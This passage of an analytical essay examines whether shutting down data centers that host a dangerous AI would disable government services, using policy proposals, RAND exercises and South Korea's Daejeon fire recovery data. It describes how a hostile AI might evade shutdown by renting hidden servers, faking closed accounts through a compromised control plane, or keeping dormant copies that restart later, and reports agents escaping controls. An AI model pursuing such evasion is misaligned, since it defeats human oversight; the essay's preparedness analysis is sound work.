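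The evidence also includes no cut that was both broad and long. The Afghan cut was the only one that removed a whole layer of infrastructure, and it lasted two days. The cuts that lasted weeks or months were all much narrower. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous model shut down might need a broad cut that lasts, and would have to maintain it while its own agencies and the public asked for their services back.

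## Would a state disable itself by cutting sites that host AI?

People who doubt that AI could become dangerous often point out that humans can turn off the servers. One objection is that a government's own systems may depend on those servers, so it would disable itself as well. The objection rests on five claims:

1. A dangerous AI would run at sites that the state can reach.
2. Essential government systems run at the same sites, or depend on the same shared layers.
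3. A cut could not spare those systems.
4. The government could not resume them elsewhere in time.
5. Losing them would cripple the state, or the prospect of losing them would deter officials from ordering the cut.

All five conditions must be true of the same cut. Closing one AI company's account with a cloud provider would probably stop few government systems. Shutting down the whole provider would stop many more, but it would also give officials much more reason to look for a narrower option.

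### Can the state reach the machines?

In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considered whether humans could simply unplug a hostile AI. He accepted that most AI servers might be in a few areas, and that humans could attack or shut down those areas if AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity. But he expected a large population of AIs to prepare for this. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He thought the authorities would struggle to find these servers because they would officially belong to humans.

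Karnofsky's argument is about whether humans could reach the servers, not what else runs on them. If he is right, the first claim is false, but the state would still lose any government systems at the sites it cut, while the AI kept running elsewhere.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems already run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull." Companies are therefore developing layers of software to detect suspicious behavior, stop AI agents and turn off the resources they need. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

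An AI that escaped would still need time to set itself up elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period in which a capable system is operating independently but has no redundant copies. During that period it depends on machines that people can identify, so disconnecting a few sites might be enough to contain it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three methods a government could try after that period had ended and that might work worldwide. The United States could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse by exploding nuclear weapons in space, shut down the internet, or release specialized AI programs to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer found none of them reliable.

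He left out cutting power to data centers because it is too local to stop an AI that has spread around the world. But he suggested that if the authorities could identify the targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. The first claim is therefore most plausible early in an emergency, and for a state with the sites on its own territory.

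### Do government systems depend on those machines?

Some government systems share infrastructure with AI. A ministry that rents servers in a public cloud region may share nearly every layer of that infrastructure with an AI company, but a campus built only to train AI may hold no government systems.

A government service can also depend on the AI itself. Suppose a pension office uses a model to read applications and send each one to the right clerk. If officials withdrew the model, applications would pile up even though every government server was still running. Such cases will probably become more common. After the Daejeon fire, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) proposed making public services "AI-native" as well as protecting them from disasters.

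A second data center doesn't help with this kind of dependence. If the pension office kept a copy of its system in another city and ran the same model there, officials would have to stop that one too. The office could switch to another company's model, as the Pentagon planned to do after the ban on Claude. But if officials suspected that several companies' models had the same flaw, they might want to stop all of them, and the office would need staff who could still sort applications by hand.

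Gruetzemacher calls an extreme version of this "slow capture". Over several years, organizations come to depend on AI for important work, people lose the skills to do it themselves, and supervision weakens. A shutdown can then become very damaging without anyone attacking anything. The objection that a state would disable itself is therefore likely to get stronger over time, even if governments move all their servers away from AI-hosting sites.

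### Could a cut spare government systems?

Whether a state would disable itself depends mostly on how broad the cut is. The table assumes that the government runs ordinary services at the site or rents computing from the company.

| Cut | What the state would probably lose | How much |
|---|---|---|
| One model or account | Services that use that model or account | Little, unless essential work depends on it |
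| The AI chips at a site | AI that agencies run on those chips | Little, if the chips have their own circuits |
| A site's network links | Every service there that has no working copy elsewhere | Little in a commercial zone with good backups; a great deal at a site like Daejeon |
| A building's power | The same services, plus time to restart and repair machines | As for the network, but recovery takes longer |
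| A whole region | Every service without a working copy in another region | A great deal, if many agencies use it |
| A whole supplier | Services, backups and logins in all its regions | A great deal |

The loss becomes large when a cut stops both a service and its last working copy. For most systems in Daejeon in 2025, losing one building was enough to do this. For a government that mostly rents its computing and spreads its services over several zones, the loss probably grows most when the cut widens from one building to a whole region.

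Gruetzemacher's classification of emergency measures also separates single-site disruptions from larger shutdowns. Class 0 includes anything up to disrupting one data center, Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and broad parts of the network, and Class 2 includes widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. He expects few emergencies to involve only two or three data centers, because an AI that had spread beyond one site would probably be at many. If he's right, officials would rarely have an intermediate option. They could act early at one site, with little disruption to a government that has good backups, or face a much larger shutdown later.

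Narrow cuts also depend on software that the AI may have compromised. An administrator can close an account in seconds through the control plane, but an AI with administrator permissions might open another or make the account appear closed. Officials who no longer trusted the control plane would have to disconnect cables or power, which usually affects more systems.

This problem came up in RAND crisis exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into robots and other computer-controlled machines, in case their software was compromised. Data centers could similarly give AI chips their own circuits and network links, so that staff could disconnect them by hand without stopping the tax portal in the next room. This separation is much easier to arrange when a company builds the site than during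 an emergency.

### What would proposed laws let officials cut?

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed emergency powers that would allow different kinds of cut.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill targets models rather than buildings. As drafted, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop running the model, suspend particular accounts, end all users' access and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps.

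The bill partly addresses collateral damage. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. A company that received an emergency order would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. But the order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The section on orders does not repeat the duty to consider infrastructure, so a secretary in a hurry might not check which agencies were using the model.

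An earlier version of the model would be a good substitute if the fault was new, but a poor one if the developer had trained both versions the same way and did not know what had gone wrong.

The British proposal is broader. Alex Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, would let the government give a minister power to shut down whole data centers or only the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven other members of Parliament, from several parties, supported it.

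Sobel's amendment defines catastrophic risk to include large-scale disruption to essential services. Shutting down a data center could itself cause such disruption, but the amendment doesn't require the minister to find out what else is in the building or to protect it. Operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises, though, which might reveal such problems. Parliament would receive the minister's reasons within seven days, and the High Court could order compensation for an operator.

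The amendment also requires a review, and measures to prevent another incident, before a data center can reopen. This is sensible for the AI, but a land registry in the same building might have to stay offline until an unrelated investigation ended. An order to shut down only the AI systems would avoid this, if the operator could carry it out.

The House of Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June 2026. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers, including the power to shut down data centers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. This suggests that the Commons had not added such powers to the bill. The Lords were due to examine the bill in detail in September, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

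ITPro also reports the view that British companies should reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The proposed powers would not let a minister close a site in another country, even if both British services and the dangerous model depended on it.

### Could the government resume its services in time?

Nothing public suggests that the Daejeon center hosts a large AI model, but South Korea has published enough about the center to estimate what would happen if the government shut the whole site down and could not reopen it for months.

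The center has 693 systems. The committee plans active-active designs for 42 of them and active-standby designs for another 55. 한 reports that these 97 systems are all in grades A1 and A2 but doesn't say how many are in each. Since the government wants A1 systems to run active-active and A2 systems to have a standby, most likely 42 are in A1 and 55 are in A2. The government is building recovery arrangements for 13 of the 97 now and for the remaining 121 systems in A1 to A3 afterward, so the top three grades have 134 systems in total. Of these, 37 are in A3. The other 559 systems at the center must be in A4.

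This breakdown is an inference, not an official count. It would undercount systems in the higher grades if some were missing from the plan because they already had recovery arrangements.

The next table shows how many systems could still be down if each one took its full time limit to come back. The last column shows what happened after the fire, when the center had 709 systems (or 647, by the first count).

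| Time after the shutdown | Down if every target is met | Down after the 2025 fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 651 of 693 (94%) | All |
| 12 hours | 596 (86%) | All |
| About 3 days | 596 (86%) | 600 of 647 (93%) |
| 5 days | 559 (81%) | No count |
| About 13 days | 559 (81%) | 516 of 709 (73%) |
| About 19 days | 559 (81%) | 400 of 709 (56%) |
| 3 weeks | 0 | No count |
| About 7 weeks | 0 | 16 of 709 (2%) |

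The targets would allow more systems to be down on day 19 than were actually down at that point after the fire. The average outage would still be shorter, at about 17 days, whereas the actual average was about 25. The targets are upper limits, and staff would probably restore many A4 systems earlier. If they restored them at a steady pace over the three weeks, the average would fall to about nine days.

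The order of recovery would improve much more than the average. All 97 systems in A1 and A2 would be running within 12 hours, whereas 10 of the 40 systems in the old top grade were still down 15 days after the fire. The systems that could take three weeks to recover include agency home pages, digital libraries and office messengers. Losing these for that long would be a serious nuisance but wouldn't stop the state from working.

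If the targets were met, the government could resume its most important systems hosted in Daejeon in time. For now, it probably could not do so for many of them, because the planned recovery systems are not finished. A cut in December 2026 would leave many services without a recovery system to switch to.

The targets also apply to individual systems, but people rely on services that may need several systems to work. If an A1 system can't work without a system in A4, the service may be down for three weeks regardless of the A1 target. If this were true of one in ten of the 97 top systems, about ten important services would be affected. The grades can only reflect dependencies that agencies knew about.

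The 559 A4 systems would also need somewhere to restart, because off-site backups preserve their data but do not provide servers. If only Daejeon were cut, the government could buy servers for another center or rent them from a private cloud. If it had also shut down the Korean cloud companies in the same emergency, it could not rent servers, and those companies' customers would be trying to buy them too.

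Reopening Daejeon itself might take longer than repairing it did after the fire. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove a hostile AI before they end a cut, because otherwise they would face the same threat again. The AI might have hidden copies of itself on people's own devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions ease. He thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do so except after an enormous disaster. Replacing the equipment at Daejeon would affect the government systems there much as the fire did.

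### What would officials need to manage the emergency?

Even a short outage may be too long for the systems that officials use to respond. Officials need to talk to each other, find out which sites are affected and warn the public. After the Daejeon fire, they struggled even to find out which services had failed. If an AI were still active somewhere, security staff would also need computers to search for it.

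Vermeer raises this problem when he discusses an electromagnetic pulse. He argues that it would be counterproductive to destroy computers, communications and power that humans might need to fight the AI. He also notes that shutting down the internet would only contain an AI, and that people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. A government would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it cut a region that held its email or security tools.

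Isolating a site might also lock out the people best able to help. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted the government to be able to analyze AI models quickly, but many noted that most of the experts work for private companies. An AI company's engineers could do little if their tools and records were at the site the government had isolated.

Managing an emergency takes far less computing than running a government. Officials could keep a separate phone and messaging system, a few computers for analysis, and offline copies of the inventory and the restart instructions. This would cost little compared with active-active copies of major systems. The South Korean committee's task force recommended that the Gongju center be protected against electromagnetic pulses and chemical, biological and radiological attack, and serve as a last refuge for data. This would keep the records safe, but officials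 would also need servers and working connections to use them during a crisis.

### Would the loss cripple the state or deter officials?

South Korea continued to function after the Daejeon fire, so cutting a site of that size would be very unlikely to cripple a comparable state, especially if officials could prepare for it.

Nobody has ever shut down a whole large cloud company, and doing so might cause more damage outside government than inside it. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days across a region or country could cause severe shocks to supply chains. He is even more concerned about cutting general power supplies, which could stop life-support equipment and disrupt food and water for billions of people. Even a government with perfect backups of its own systems could be overwhelmed by the number of people who needed its help.

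Whether the damage from a cut would deter officials depends on what they expect to happen without it. A state sure it faced a catastrophe would probably accept weeks without residence certificates. Gruetzemacher's rule is that officials should order a given class of cut when the damage from the AI roughly reaches the damage the cut would do.

They are unlikely to be sure, however. Suppose a cut would cost 250 billion won, about what the Korean Association for Public Administration estimated for lost data, work and time after the fire. Suppose also that a dangerous AI would do 25 trillion won of damage if nobody stopped it. If the cut is certain to work, it is worth ordering when the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 250 billion divided by 25 trillion, or 1 percent. If better backups halve the cost of the cut, this threshold falls to 0.5 percent.

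Now suppose that officials wait a week for better evidence. By then the AI may have copied itself elsewhere, so the cut has only a 20 percent chance of stopping it, and the threshold rises to 5 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the week is likely to show whether the danger is real, but the cut may no longer work by the time officials have good evidence. These numbers are invented, and the threshold would be far lower if millions of lives were at risk.

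Officials may also need much more than 1 percent before they act. Everyone would see the outage and know who had ordered it, but officials would struggle to prove that it had prevented a catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. Karnofsky expected that the scale of the threat could remain unclear while AIs gathered resources, and that humans would hesitate to attack.

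There is little evidence on how officials might choose, but the RAND exercises provide some. RAND ran the same scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants, 17 of whom were current or former US officials. The participants played senior members of the government after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set one week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

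Participants thought data centers that might be compromised should be isolated, whoever was behind the attack. They were much less confident about larger measures. They doubted that the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls on a wide scale, and they asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency action. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them favor stronger action, even if it was disruptive.

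This supports the idea that officials would cut one site fairly readily but hesitate to cut a whole region or supplier. But the exercises lasted only two hours each, and no participant had to answer to a family whose benefits had stopped, so real officials might be slower.

Competition with other states could also deter a state from cutting sites that host AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, discusses this competition mainly in economic and military terms. In the blogger's account, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of its economic power once AI can do most work. A government might then refuse to cut its AI-hosting sites for fear of falling behind its rivals, even if none of its own services ran there. Participants in the RAND exercises saw a possible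 way around this, which was to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was to blame. But they would have wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, so they first had to know who was responsible.

Better backups would make leaders less likely to hesitate over a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize one if they know the harm will be manageable. To know this, they need to have tested the backups, because an official who has only been told that a standby site exists can't be sure that pensions will be paid on time.
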